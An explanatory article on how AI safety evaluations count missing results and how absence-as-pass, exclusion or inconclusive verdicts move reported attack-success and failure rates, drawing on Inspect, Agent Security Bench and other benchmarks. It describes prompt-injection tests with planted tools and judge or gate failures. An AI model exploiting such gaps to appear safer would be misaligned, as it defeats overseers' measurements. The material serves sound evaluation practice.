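# How AI evaluations and audits treat missing results, and when absence is counted as a pass

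## What does a missing result mean in a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a set of tests that measures how often the system does something harmful, or how often an attacker can make it do so. Researchers, companies and governments use the results to compare models and to decide whether a defence works. Software usually grades the responses. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, describes automated evaluations as tests in which a program does this grading, often with help from another large language model (LLM).

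A safety evaluation often ends with fewer results than planned because requests fail, programs crash, or graders reply with something the software cannot read. The evaluator still publishes a rate, and that rate depends on how the software handles the missing results, which some pipelines count as safe.

### From prompt to published rate

Agent Security Bench (ASB) is a public test of how well LLM agents resist attack. These agents are models that plan a task and call software tools to carry it out. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studies a 400-case subset of ASB. In one case, the agent plays a psychological counsellor and has two harmless tools. ASB adds a third, DiagnosisManipulation, whose description contains the attacker's instruction.

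The *harness* is the software that runs the agent on the cases and computes the score. It sends the model the task and the list of tools, then saves the transcript. A scorer searches the transcript for the attacker's goal, a text that the planted tool returns if the agent calls it. The verdict is 1 if the text is there and 0 otherwise, and the harness stores it as the *record* of the case. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of cases with a verdict of 1, and readers take a lower ASR to mean a safer agent.

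Many harms leave no fixed text to search for, so to detect them the harness passes the output to a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's output or an agent's transcript.

A case can drop out at any step along this path. For example, the attack may never reach the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) documents a harness defect that let through only 4 of 43 attack payloads, the texts that carry the attacker's instruction. When a payload doesn't arrive, the agent can still finish its task without a crash and leave an ordinary-looking record, even though no attack took place.

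A result can also be missing because the request to the model failed. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that read images as well as text, lists errors that its software does not keep retrying: the provider's content inspection blocks the input, the input exceeds the model's context window (how much it can take in at once), the provider has disabled the model, or the login details are wrong. With agents, the client program can also crash partway through a run.

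Even when an output comes back, the judge may give no verdict on it. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on office work, this happened on nine runs, either because the provider refused the judge's request or because of a *parse failure*, meaning the software could not extract the expected verdict from the reply. A verdict can also disappear after the judge has given it. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, found scanners for software vulnerabilities in which a later step discarded a correct finding or an older stored result overrode it.

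The *planned population* is all the cases that the evaluator meant to examine, whether or not a result came back. A *missing result* is a planned case with no usable verdict, whatever the cause. *Coverage* is the share of the planned population that received a usable verdict. A *silent drop* is a loss that the report does not disclose. Evron counts a loss as disclosed only if the report, or an output file that the documentation points to, names the lost item or shows a count of skipped items that the reader can tie to it. A line in a console log does not qualify, because readers of the report never see the console.

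If the agent receives the attack and does nothing, that is a measured result, not a missing one. Bounite and Iklassov score such a run as a failed attack and reserve "not measured" for server errors, rejected requests, crashes and runs cut off before any action. They also report how often the agent acts at all, because an agent that never acts is useless to its user as well as to an attacker. Similarly, the *Scoring Policy* of Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, counts an empty answer from the tested model as wrong but leaves the case unscored if the grader's reply is unreadable.

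### Clean, wrongly cleared, or never examined

Evron lists three possible readings of a vulnerability scan without findings, and they apply to any safety test. A report that shows no violation for an output looks the same under all three. First, the output may be a *clean output*, meaning that the judge examined it and it contains no violation. Second, the judge may have examined it and missed a violation. Third, either the output never reached the judge or its verdict never reached the report.

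A missed violation is an error by the judge. An established way to estimate how common such errors are is to have people label a sample of the outputs and compare their labels with the judge's. In *EviSafe*, two annotators labelled 200 records without seeing the judge's output, and the judge's main decision matched the labels they settled on in 92.5% of them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much worse result from a pilot with 54 outputs. The author had marked 11 of them as carrying a safety risk, and the judge reproduced none of those 11 labels. Its overall agreement on safety risk was 72.2%, lower than the 79.6% that a judge would have scored by always answering "no risk". The pilot is tiny, the labels come from one person, and the judge could see the answer key, so the figures are weak evidence about judges in general. They do show that a judge can agree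 with human labels on most outputs and still miss every output labelled as a risk.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human grades cannot help with outputs that never got a verdict, because the validation sample includes only outputs the judge graded. An evaluator could truthfully report 92.5% agreement with human graders after losing a third of the cases. A judge that misses violations needs better instructions or a replacement, whereas a case without a verdict needs to be rerun, which requires someone to know that it is missing.

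### Four ways to count a missing case

Suppose an evaluation has ten planned attack cases, and seven received a usable verdict. The attack succeeded in two of those and failed in five. The other three results are missing because the server rejected one request, one run crashed, and one of the judge's replies could not be parsed. Coverage is 7/10, or 70%.

An evaluator can treat a missing result in four ways. *Absence-as-pass* counts it as clean, safe or compliant, and *absence-as-fail* counts it as a violation. *Exclusion* drops it from both the numerator and the denominator. The fourth option is to give the unmeasured case a separate verdict, *inconclusive*, alongside pass and fail.

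| Convention | What the three missing cases become | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Absence-as-pass | failed attacks | ASR 2/10 = 20% |
| Exclusion | nothing; they leave the count | ASR 2/7 ≈ 29% |
| Absence-as-fail | successful attacks | ASR 5/10 = 50% |
| Inconclusive | a separate category | 2 succeeded, 5 failed, 3 not measured; ASR 2/7 ≈ 29% of measured cases, 30% inconclusive |

The agent and the transcripts are the same in every row. An evaluator who wanted to make the agent look safe could report 20% without changing any verdict.

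ASB counts missing results as passes. As Bounite and Iklassov point out, it treats a run that fails for reasons unrelated to security as a failed attack. This makes the agent look safer. Code that records a zero whenever something goes wrong can cause the same problem. On a test of mathematical ability, the zero counts as a wrong answer, so a builder may regard it as the strict choice. If the same line is copied into a test that reports an attack success rate, each crash makes the model look safer.

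Inspect excludes unscored cases, and *EviSafe* likewise counts a judged case only when the software can parse and score the required model outputs. The 29% is correct for the seven scored cases. Applying it to all ten assumes that the missing three would have turned out roughly like the rest. That may be true if a random network fault caused the loss, but it will not be if a content filter blocked the most harmful inputs.

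Excluding missing results and marking them inconclusive both give 29%, but they differ in what is reported with that rate. Bounite and Iklassov report the share of inconclusive cases with every ASR, to show how much of the planned population the rate leaves out. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems in closed loops, makes the same distinction with two performance figures. The first is how well the evaluator did where it declared the evidence sufficient, and the second is how often the full system returned a correct and usable result among all scheduled opportunities. If all seven verdicts in the example are right, the two scores are 7/7 and 7/10.

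Counting a missing result as a fail makes most sense where the verdict triggers an action. Bounite and Iklassov also study LLM gates, in which a judge decides whether an agent may carry out a proposed tool call. In the gate they propose, a judge that contradicts itself too often yields no decision, and the system then denies the action or passes it to a human, which causes some delay. However, the 50% in the table is no more a measurement of an agent's vulnerability than the 20%, because both fill in three outcomes that nobody observed.

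A single test can also combine these conventions. A function in *LibCommon VerdictControl*, a code library from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets the verdict to inconclusive after a timeout, fail after an error and pass otherwise. Engineers who test telephone networks have long used "inconclusive" as a third verdict, so AI evaluators would hardly need to invent one.

### Why nobody has to choose absence-as-pass

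Evaluations often count missing results as passes even though nobody chose that convention deliberately. If all ten cases are missing, absence-as-fail gives an ASR of 100%. Exclusion gives 0/0, which is undefined and may at least stop the program. The inconclusive verdict reports ten cases as not measured. Absence-as-pass gives an ASR of 0%, the best possible score.

A programmer can arrive at that 0% by writing a sensible rule that collects the results, counts the violations, and returns a pass if the count is zero. If there are no results, the count is zero and the rule returns a pass. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a software release gate with this flaw and notes that, before counting violations, the program had removed the cases that failed to run. The rule therefore checked only the remaining cases, which could not show that others were missing.

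Programming languages build in the same behaviour. Python's function `all()` checks whether every element of a collection is true, and it also returns true "if the iterable is empty", according to the documentation quoted by Schiessl in *The Built-In all() Function*. The code returns false at the first element that fails and true if it reaches the end, which it does immediately when there are no elements. In *Built In Functions*, Yoo (2013) gave a surprised learner on a Python mailing list the logicians' name for this, vacuous truth. Every element of an empty collection has the property, since there are no counterexamples. "All outputs were safe" is therefore logically true of zero outputs, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that there were outputs and that someone looked at them.

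A verdict with only two values can also turn a missing result into a pass. In Bounite and Iklassov's notation, ASB assigns each case *c* a verdict *y*(*c*) of either 0 or 1, so a crashed run has to be recorded as one of the two. Suppose a harness starts every record at 0 and changes it to 1 when it finds the attacker's text. A crashed run contains no such text, so its record stays at 0, even though no code deals with crashes. Bounite and Iklassov add a third value, written ⊥, for a run that failed to measure anything. Jeon makes the same complaint about build systems, where a green light can mean either "checked and fine" or "not checked".

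### When silence is evidence

Reporting only exceptions can still be sensible. If a reviewer has read all 1,000 transcripts and found three violations, the report can list just those three, and the reader can infer that the other 997 transcripts had none. The reader can infer this only because the reviewer examined every planned item and would have found and listed any violation. The reader also needs some way of knowing this, such as a count of the items examined alongside the count planned.

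How strongly an item's absence from the list of flagged items suggests that it is clean depends heavily on coverage. Let *c* be the coverage, or the share of items the check examines, *s* the chance that it flags a violation in an item it examines, and *f* the chance that it flags a clean item by mistake. If items with violations and clean items are equally likely to go unexamined, an item with a violation stays off the list with probability 1 − *cs*, and a clean item with probability 1 − *cf*. Absence from the list is evidence that an item is clean only to the extent that the second probability exceeds the first.

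Suppose one item in ten contains a violation, and a check catches 90% of the violations it examines and never raises a false alarm. If the check examines every item, an item that isn't on the list of exceptions has about a 1.1% chance of containing a violation. If it examines only half, and we don't know which half, the chance is about 5.8%. If it examines none, the chance is 10%, the same as without the check, even though the list of exceptions is empty.

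Even high coverage can mislead if the missing items are the ones with violations. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are harmful and a content filter keeps those 10 from reaching the judge, coverage is 99% and the list of violations is empty. *DEPUTYBENCH* contains a milder example, in which three of the nine runs without a judge verdict were found harmful when rescored under a later version of the scoring rules. This did not affect the benchmark's safety figures, because it uses fixed checks rather than the judge to decide what is harmful. Nine runs are also too few to establish a pattern.

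An evaluation can check case by case whether its records are good enough to support a verdict of safe. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with files and tools in a workspace, does this for every run in which no unsafe signal appears. If the records are not good enough, it counts the run as inconclusive. A run in which the agent fails its task can still count as safe if the records support that verdict.

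Another way is to require a recorded result for every check. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a 2011 standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for automated security checklists, requires a result record for every rule the user selected. The possible results include "pass", "fail", "error" for a check that could not finish, "unknown" for output the testing tool could not interpret, and "notchecked" for a rule the software never evaluated. A missing record for a selected rule is therefore a defect in the report and can't be read as a pass.

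## How does evaluation software turn a missing result into a score?

Inspect, the framework that leaves unreadable grades out of its count, has a written rule for most of the ways a case can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, develops it as open-source software. An evaluator writes or picks a *scorer*, a function that turns what the model did on one case into a value, and Inspect averages the values into a metric such as accuracy.

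### What a scorer can return

Inspect gives the author of a scorer four options. The scorer can return a verdict, and the case then counts toward the metric whether the answer was right or wrong. It can raise an error, which stops it with an error message and no score. If it finishes without reaching a verdict, it can return "unscored", and Inspect then stores the value NaN ("not a number") with a reason and leaves the case out of the metric. It can also return None, Python's empty value, which leaves no score entry.

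| What the scorer does | In the denominator? | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a verdict | Yes | One more scored case |
| Raises an error | No | An error message stored with the case |
| Returns "unscored" | No | One more unscored case |
| Returns None | No | No score entry, and no change in the unscored count |

The documentation gives an example run of four cases. The model gets the first right and the second wrong, the scorer fails with an error on the third, and the grader's reply on the fourth is unreadable. Accuracy is 1/2, and the results list two scored cases and one unscored.

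Suppose the third case had failed earlier, while the model was still working on the task, and the evaluator had configured Inspect to score the partial work in such cases. If the scorer marks that work incorrect, the case enters the denominator and accuracy becomes 1/3. The fourth case stays out, so this run applies absence-as-fail to one missing result and exclusion to the other. Applying absence-as-fail to both would give 1/4.

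In the first version, two of the four cases have no verdict, but Inspect counts only one as unscored because it records errors separately. With one scorer and one attempt per case, subtracting the scored cases from the total gives the full number without a verdict, whatever the cause. An Inspect log on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the total number of cases alongside the numbers completed, scored and unscored.

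### Whose output failed?

Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark the tested model's answer incorrect if it isn't in the format the task requires, but a case goes unscored if the grader's reply doesn't end with a grade as instructed. The reasoning is that following the format is part of the model's task, whereas the grader is part of the measuring instrument. Inspect has five standard labels for the cause of these failures: three for the tested model (wrong format, refusal, empty reply), one for the grader and one for other scorer failures. The labels are optional, so a record without one may still be a failed measurement.

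According to a copy of Inspect's change log kept by Safety CLI, Inspect used to produce an error when a multiple-choice question had no readable answer, and a later version scored the question as incorrect. Llama 3 and 3.1 models often failed to yield an answer, according to the same entry. For such models, the update alone would lower the reported accuracy, because questions that were previously left out of the denominator now count as wrong.

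Some failures are hard to attribute to either the model or the evaluation harness. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for the scoring functions, describes a time limit for parsing. If parsing the model's answer takes too long, the answer counts as incorrect; if parsing the reference answer takes too long, the case goes unscored. The time is measured on the evaluator's own machine, and the page warns that other work on that machine affects it. A busy computer can therefore cause a correct answer to be marked incorrect, so the model loses credit because of a fault in the harness.

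Limits on time, messages or tokens raise a similar problem. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older page, explains that a case that hits such a limit produces no error. Inspect still scores the case, nearly always as incorrect. This is reasonable for a puzzle the model was never going to solve, but less so for an attack test. Bounite and Iklassov count a run that stops before any action as not measured.

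A provider's content filter can also cut off the tested model. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* calls this a model refusal. By default, the software doesn't treat a refusal as an error, so the case continues and the scorer grades whatever the agent produced. Evaluators can make it an error by turning on the `fail_on_refusal` setting. Scoring a blocked request makes sense if customers will use the model behind the same filter, since the block is part of how the product behaves. Treating it as an error is right when the evaluation is meant to measure what the model would do by itself, because the filter has prevented that measurement.

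### Settings for errors

Three settings control what happens to a case after an error. The first, `fail_on_error`, sets how many errors the run can have before Inspect aborts it. By default, Inspect aborts at the first error, so the accuracy of 0.5 in the four-case example can appear only if the evaluator has relaxed the default settings. A value of 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of cases, 5 allows five errors, and False allows any number. UK AISI suggests that an evaluator might accept some errors during development and none in production.

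With a tolerance of 10%, an evaluation of 1,000 cases can finish normally even if 100 of them fail. Inspect does not score the failed cases, but it shows a warning in the terminal and in its log viewer. The terminal warning does not count as disclosure by Evron's standard.

The second setting, `retry_on_error`, reruns a failed case up to a limit the evaluator sets. Retrying is a natural response to a dropped connection, but UK AISI warns that it can distort the results if the errors are not random. In its example, only certain inputs trigger a bug, so the agent gets more attempts at those inputs and possibly a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the results of retried cases differ from the rest.

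Retries can also raise the share of cases that get a score without making the result less biased. As an invented example, suppose an agent carries out a harmful act in 40% of attempts, half of those attempts crash before they are scored, and harmless attempts never crash. Without retries, 80% of cases get a score, and 25% of the scored cases show the harmful act. With one retry per crash, 96% of cases get a score, but the reported rate of harmful acts is still 25% instead of 40%.

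A retry happens only after an error, and it repeats the tested model's work as well as the scoring. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that the built-in scorers query each grader only once, even if the verdict is unreadable. So the tested model may get a fresh attempt at the task if the request to the grader fails with an error, but not if the grader's verdict is unreadable.

The third setting, `score_on_error`, produced the 1/3 above. Once any retries have run out, the scorer grades the partial result, and the case has both an error and a score. UK AISI offers this setting for evaluations in which a crash is itself a meaningful outcome, often a failure. In an attack test, however, a crash can count as a pass. If the agent's program crashes before the agent has acted, a scorer that searches for the attacker's text returns 0, just as it would if the agent had resisted the attack. This setting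 alone can therefore reproduce the flaw that Bounite and Iklassov criticise in Agent Security Bench.

### Missing results that the counts do not show

A scorer should return `None` for cases it isn't meant to score. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives the example of a dataset that mixes programming tasks with essay questions. A scorer that runs code should return `None` for the essays, where no verdict is expected and so none is missing. If the scorer should have reached a verdict but didn't, the page says to return "unscored". The distinction depends on developers following that advice. It is easy to get into the habit of writing `return None` in Python when something goes wrong, and a scorer that does this whenever its grader fails will drop those cases without adding them to the unscored count.

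Inspect makes one exception, when a scorer returns several values at once, such as one score for accuracy and another for tone. If one of those values is None, UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains, Inspect counts it as unscored. A None that the scorer returns alone does not appear in the counts.

Repeated runs can also hide missing results. Because models answer differently each time, evaluators often run every case several times. These repetitions are called epochs in Inspect, which by default averages a case's epochs into one score before computing the metric or the counts. If one of two epochs is correct and the other is unscored, Inspect averages only the existing score, so the case gets 1.0 and the counts show one scored case and no unscored ones.

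As an extreme example, suppose an evaluation has ten cases with five epochs each, and the grader's reply is unreadable in four of the five epochs of every case. Forty of the fifty planned verdicts are missing, but the results list ten scored cases and zero unscored. The individual epoch scores in the log still contain the forty gaps, but a reader would have to know to look there. Averaging can also discard the reasons for the gaps if they differ between epochs.

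A run can have the status "success" even if some of its cases ended in errors. With `score_on_error` on and `fail_on_error` off, a run always ends with that status. After a crash of the entire program, UK AISI also lets an evaluator close the unfinished cases as errors, so that a few hanging cases don't block the run. If every expected case is then final, the recovered log also gets the status "success", which means that no case is waiting to run. The evaluator can cap how many cases may be closed this way, to guard against closing out a run in which an outage stopped most of them.

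Bugs can cause the same losses without anyone choosing them. UK AISI's *Changelog* for October 2026 lists a fix for damaged logs, which had been read as empty and now raise an error. It lists another for a bug where an interruption could drop an already scored case from the log. Two text-comparison scorers had been giving a perfect score when automatic clean-up reduced the reference answer to an empty string. The changelog doesn't include the number of evaluations these bugs affected.

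### Why the same zero can help or hurt

Inspect's usual conversion scores a correct answer as 1, a partly correct one as 0.5, and both an incorrect answer and "no answer" as 0. Counting a missing result as 0 lowers an ability score, but it makes the model look safer when the metric counts harmful acts. Suppose an agent did something harmful in the first of four cases and nothing harmful in the second, and the other two have no verdict. The rate of harm is 1/2 among the cases with verdicts, but it falls to 1/4 if the harness records a 0 for each missing verdict.

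Whether scoring a missing grade as zero helps or hurts a model on a safety test depends on which outcome scores 1. UK AISI shows a template for measuring sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, in which the grader marks a response "correct" if it does *not* reinforce the belief. A zero for a missing grade then counts against the model. Another evaluator could report the share of sycophantic responses in the same transcripts, in which case the zero would count in the model's favour.

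LatticeFlow, which sells evaluation software, warns its users about scoring missing results as 0. The example in its *Python Scorers* measures how often a system rejects an input, scoring each rejection as 1. If the request times out, nobody knows whether the system would have rejected the input, and a 0 would lower the rate. The example code raises an error instead, and the software reports failed cases separately.

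Sample code in Inspect's documentation shows how a default from ability testing could spread. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* includes a pass-rate function that returns 0.0 if it receives no scores. That is the worst possible pass rate, so the mistake would at least attract attention. But if someone adapts the function to report a violation rate and keeps that line, an evaluation in which every case failed to produce a score would report 0% violations. Another function on the page, `aggregate()`, returns NaN when nothing is left to average. It raises an error for a missing value by default, and the evaluation's author must explicitly choose to skip the value or count it as zero.

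UK AISI explains that, by default, Inspect also converts any text label it does not recognise, including "pass", to 0.0. If a scorer returned "violation" and "clean" without its own conversion table, both labels would become 0, and the average violation rate would be 0% however the agent had behaved.

*Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidance for Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests built on Inspect, tells authors to let most errors crash the program, since "Failing fast is better than silently running broken code." It also recommends checking whether a value is None instead of using the shorter Python test `if not foo`, which treats None and an empty list alike. If a scan returns a list of violations, an empty list means the scan ran and found nothing, while None could mean that it never ran. Code that reports "clean" whenever `not violations` is true reports both cases as clean.

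MLflow, a widely used open-source platform for building and evaluating machine-learning systems, lets users choose how to handle missing results when they combine several scorers into an ensemble. The user supplies a function that merges the scorers' results. If a scorer fails or returns an empty assessment, MLflow passes None to that function, which "decides how to treat them", according to a comment in the source code. MLflow therefore doesn't automatically score a missing result as zero, but the function receives the same value for a crash as for an empty assessment. An ordinary rule such as "report a violation if any scorer found one" would report no violation if every scorer had failed.

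### What three benchmarks chose

How a benchmark scores missing responses can matter a great deal for a particular model. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the analysis of language and literature, and scored missing and blank responses as zero. In one part of the study, the models answered up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions. Of the 36,227 responses, 860 (2.4%) were generation failures, and 757 of those came from one model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, which lost 35.5% of its responses.

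With those failures scored as zero, the reasoning model got 19.3% of the maximum score, compared with 27.9% for the related Ministral 3 14B Instruct. Foster and colleagues then left out the failed responses and the 23 questions on which every version had failed. On the remaining 199 questions, the reasoning model led the Instruct model by 29.8% to 28.3%.

This doesn't show that the reasoning model is better. In an earlier run it left no blanks, and human assessors still rated it lower, at 29.7% versus 34.9%. The two runs used different judges and different sampling settings for the reasoning model. The failed records contained numerical codes for pieces of text but no readable answer, so either the model or the surrounding software could have been at fault. The cause would matter a great deal under Inspect's attribution rule but makes no difference under LALA's.

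The convention hardly mattered elsewhere in LALA. The earlier run had 41 blanks among 4,012 responses, spread over four models. When Foster and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered, no score moved by more than 1.3 points and the top eight places stayed the same.

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models 2,440 management dilemmas with two options each. In 1,428 of them, one option achieves a business goal but harms people, and the other is safe. The remaining 1,012 are controls in which the harm is only to objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would pursue the goal. A model that picks neither option gets the case wrong, on the grounds that a safe option was always available. The appendix calls a non-answer an "evaluation error", but the case stays in the denominator. A non-answer therefore counts as a failure to avoid harm in the first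 set and as excessive caution in the second.

Most models gave no usable answer in fewer than 5% of cases. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a cap on its reasoning length, which gave no usable answer in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% without the cap. Without the cap, the rate at which it avoided harm in the first set rose from 34.31% to 56.02%, and the rate at which it pursued the goal in the controls rose from 48.42% to 84.58%. Simhi and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that longer reasoning can help with such dilemmas, though they advise caution about the capped results.

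The caution is well placed, as some arithmetic on their figures shows. They give one non-answer rate for both sets together. If it was about the same in each, then among the cases it did answer, the capped model avoided harm in about 62% and pursued the goal in about 87%. Both are slightly higher than without the cap. Most or all of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning may come from the model finishing its answer. And if the benchmark had counted silence as harm avoided, the capped model would have scored about 79% on the first set in place of 34%. (How far such choices can move a rate in general is the subject of the next section.)

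The third benchmark comes from *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a single-author study that gave models the same safety prompts many times and used GPT-4o mini to label every response. The software expects each label in a fixed data format. If it cannot read the judge's reply, it searches the text for one of the permitted labels. If it finds none, it records "unknown" without asking the judge again, and counts that as a safety failure of the tested model.

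This is absence-as-fail, applied to a fault that Inspect would leave unscored. Broadwater reports no unknown labels in 72,620 judged outputs, so counting them as failures, as safe or not at all would have given the same results. Some replies may still have been badly formatted, because the text search could recover a label from them.

Unusable output from the tested models made more difference. One of the judge's labels is "gibberish", for broken or incoherent responses, and the main failure rate includes it. Broadwater compared two small models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 responses from each. If only harmful responses and missing refusals count, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.50% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 1.72%, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Including gibberish leaves Gemma's rate unchanged but raises GPT-OSS's to 7.82%, which cuts the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. A garbled reply to a dangerous request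 is useless to the person asking, but it isn't a refusal either, so the comparison between these two models depends mostly on whether the evaluator counts such replies as failures.

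## How far can missing results move a reported safety rate?

The effect of missing results on a reported safety rate depends on how many are missing and how those cases would have turned out. In MANAGERBENCH, how missing answers were treated made a large difference for one model and little difference for most of the others.

### One set of results, three rates

Suppose an evaluator plans *N* cases, observes *f* failures (unsafe outcomes, such as successful attacks) and is missing *m* results. The evaluator knows these three numbers but not *q*, the share of the missing cases that would have been failures. If the recorded verdicts are correct, the true failure rate is (*f* + *qm*)/*N*.

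Three of the four conventions amount to guessing *q*. Suppose an evaluator planned 400 cases, is missing results for 80, and observed 20 failures among the rest.

| Convention | Formula | Reported failure rate | Implied value of *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence-as-pass | *f*/*N* | 5% | 0 |
| Exclusion | *f*/(*N* − *m*) | 6.25% | 6.25%, the same as in the measured cases |
| Absence-as-fail | (*f* + *m*)/*N* | 25% | 100% |

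Evaluators who mark the missing cases inconclusive don't have to guess their results. They report a rate of 6.25% for the 320 measured cases and list the other 20% of planned cases as not measured.

The gap between the lowest and highest rates is *m*/*N*, the share of cases that are missing. This gap doesn't depend on how many failures the test found, so missing results matter most when the measured rate is low, as safety rates often are. If an evaluation of 1,000 cases finds one failure and loses ten cases, the rate is 0.1% under absence-as-pass and 1.1%, eleven times as high, under absence-as-fail.

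Excluding missing cases gives the wrong rate only if they fail more or less often than the measured ones. If *p* is the measured failure rate, *f*/(*N* − *m*), the true rate is *p* + (*m*/*N*)(*q* − *p*). In the example, if a quarter of the missing cases are failures (*q* = 25%), the true rate is 10%, which is 0.2 × (25% − 6.25%) = 3.75 points above the measured rate. Exclusion can overstate or understate the failure rate, while counting absence as a pass can only understate it, and does so whenever *q* is above zero.

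Ordinary error bars do not cover the uncertainty from missing results. A 95% confidence interval for 20 failures in 320 cases runs from roughly 4% to 9%. It accounts for chance in which cases the evaluator tested, but not for the 80 that gave no result. Testing ten times as many cases would narrow the interval to roughly 5.5% to 7%, but if a fifth of the results were still missing, the lowest and highest possible failure rates would remain 5% and 25%.

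### When the ranking reverses

Suppose an evaluator compares the system in the example, system A, with system B on the same 400 cases. System B has a usable verdict on every case and fails 40, or 10%.

A looks safer than B under absence-as-pass, with a failure rate of 5%, and under exclusion, at 6.25%. It looks much worse under absence-as-fail, at 25%. A's true number of failures is 20 + 80*q*, where *q* is the fraction of its missing results that are failures. This equals B's 40 when *q* is 0.25, so A is safer on these cases if fewer than 20 of its 80 missing results are failures, and less safe if more than 20 are.

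That tipping point is four times A's measured failure rate. Whether *q* could plausibly be that high depends on why the 80 results are missing.

Counting missing results as passes can make a system look safer because it ran on faulty equipment. Suppose two copies of the same agent each fail 10% of cases, but the second runs on a server that loses half of its results at random. The evaluator would report a failure rate of about 10% for the first copy and about 5% for the second. When both systems in a comparison have missing results, the ranking is certain only if one system's highest possible failure rate is below the other's lowest.

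### Missing at random or not

Statisticians call results *missing at random* if the missing cases would have turned out like measured cases that match them on everything the evaluator recorded. The name is a little misleading, because some kinds of prompt can still lose more results than others. Suppose half of the 400 prompts are short and half are long, and all 80 missing results come from long prompts, which run into a time limit more often. The 200 short prompts produced 4 failures, or 2%. The 120 measured long prompts produced 16, or 13.3%.

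If the missing long prompts fail as often as the measured long prompts, *q* is 13.3% and the true rate is about 7.7%. Excluding the missing results gives 6.25%, which is too low because it underweights long prompts. The evaluator can correct this because the records include prompt lengths.

Results are *missing not at random* if the chance of losing a case depends on its outcome, even among cases that otherwise look alike. This would happen if long prompts timed out mostly when the agent had started on something harmful. The agent would then fail more often on the missing long prompts than on the measured ones, but the evaluator couldn't tell from the records how much more often. Reweighting can't correct for this, so the evaluator has to recover some of the missing cases or find out why they were lost.

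This second kind is likely in safety tests. Content filters often block a request because of the same content that makes it a useful safety test. If the judge's provider refuses to process harmful material, the worst outputs will tend to go unscored. An agent that takes more steps has more chances both to crash and to do harm.

These reasons make a high *q* plausible but do not establish it. A filter might mostly stop blunt requests that the tested model would have refused anyway, which would make the missing cases safer than the measured ones. There is little direct evidence, and DEPUTYBENCH has too few unjudged runs to show whether *q* is high.

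### Recounting the unreadable verdicts

Three studies each counted their unreadable replies in more than one way. None measured an AI system's failure rate on a safety test, but they show how much a result can depend on how such replies are counted.

The largest change came from a test of safety judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) checked whether a judge changes its verdict when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. They gave each judge an agent's transcript with the original policy and then with three reworded versions, one with different sentence structure, one with synonyms, and one with the exceptions moved. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

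Weng and colleagues counted how often the verdict changed, then subtracted how often it changed when the judge received the identical prompt again. A dependable judge would score close to zero. Among the four main judges, only Gemini-3-Flash returned replies that the software couldn't read, even after up to two retries.

Gemini judged 300 transcripts. For 55 of them, the reruns with the original policy did not all give readable verdicts, so there was no baseline. The other 245, with three rewrites of the policy each, should have produced 735 comparisons, but the reply to the rewritten policy was unreadable in 153. In the remaining 582, rewording the policy changed 7.6% of verdicts beyond the baseline. When Weng and colleagues counted all 153 unreadable replies as changed verdicts, the figure rose to 26.6%. By the same calculation, counting them as unchanged would give about 6%.

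The worst case for the full sample is higher than 26.6%, because that figure leaves out the 55 transcripts without a baseline. They account for another 165 planned comparisons. If those also counted as changed verdicts, the rate would be roughly 40%. Only 582 of the 900 planned comparisons, about 65%, produced a result.

How these replies are treated also affects which judge ranks last. Weng and colleagues combine the rate with two other measures into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Gemini scores 0.41 if they leave out the unreadable replies and 0.03 if they count them as changed verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no unreadable replies, scores 0.28. Last place therefore depends on the counting rule, as Weng and colleagues accept in one place, but elsewhere they wrongly conclude that Gemini is the least reliable judge across this whole range. With the other two measures held fixed, their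 formula gives the two judges equal scores if about 40% of the 153 unreadable replies would have been changed verdicts.

Weng and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a reliability failure, whatever the verdict would have been. That is reasonable for someone choosing a judge, who needs one that returns verdicts. But treating unreadable replies this way doesn't mean that rewording the policy would have changed 26.6% of the verdicts.

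A much smaller share of missing results can matter a lot when the effect under study is small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a single-author study of 12 models, tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The software could not extract a verdict from 5,965 of the 84,088 replies (7.09%), and the main analysis excludes those replies.

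The share of unreadable replies was 9.71% in fresh conversations, 6.29% after mostly "no" answers, 7.38% after mostly "yes" answers and 6.96% after an even split. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the unreadable replies came from two models, Qwen3 30B (28.4% of its replies were unreadable) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.3%). DeepSeek V4 Flash had 4 unreadable replies out of 8,190.

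Qwen and Opus often gave long conditional answers, such as ones beginning "This depends on", which is a reason to suspect that the verdicts are missing not at random. A judge probably hedges most on borderline items, and Temkit found that earlier verdicts had about twice as much influence on items where the judge was unsure. Leaving out hedged answers may therefore remove some of the items where earlier verdicts have the most influence.

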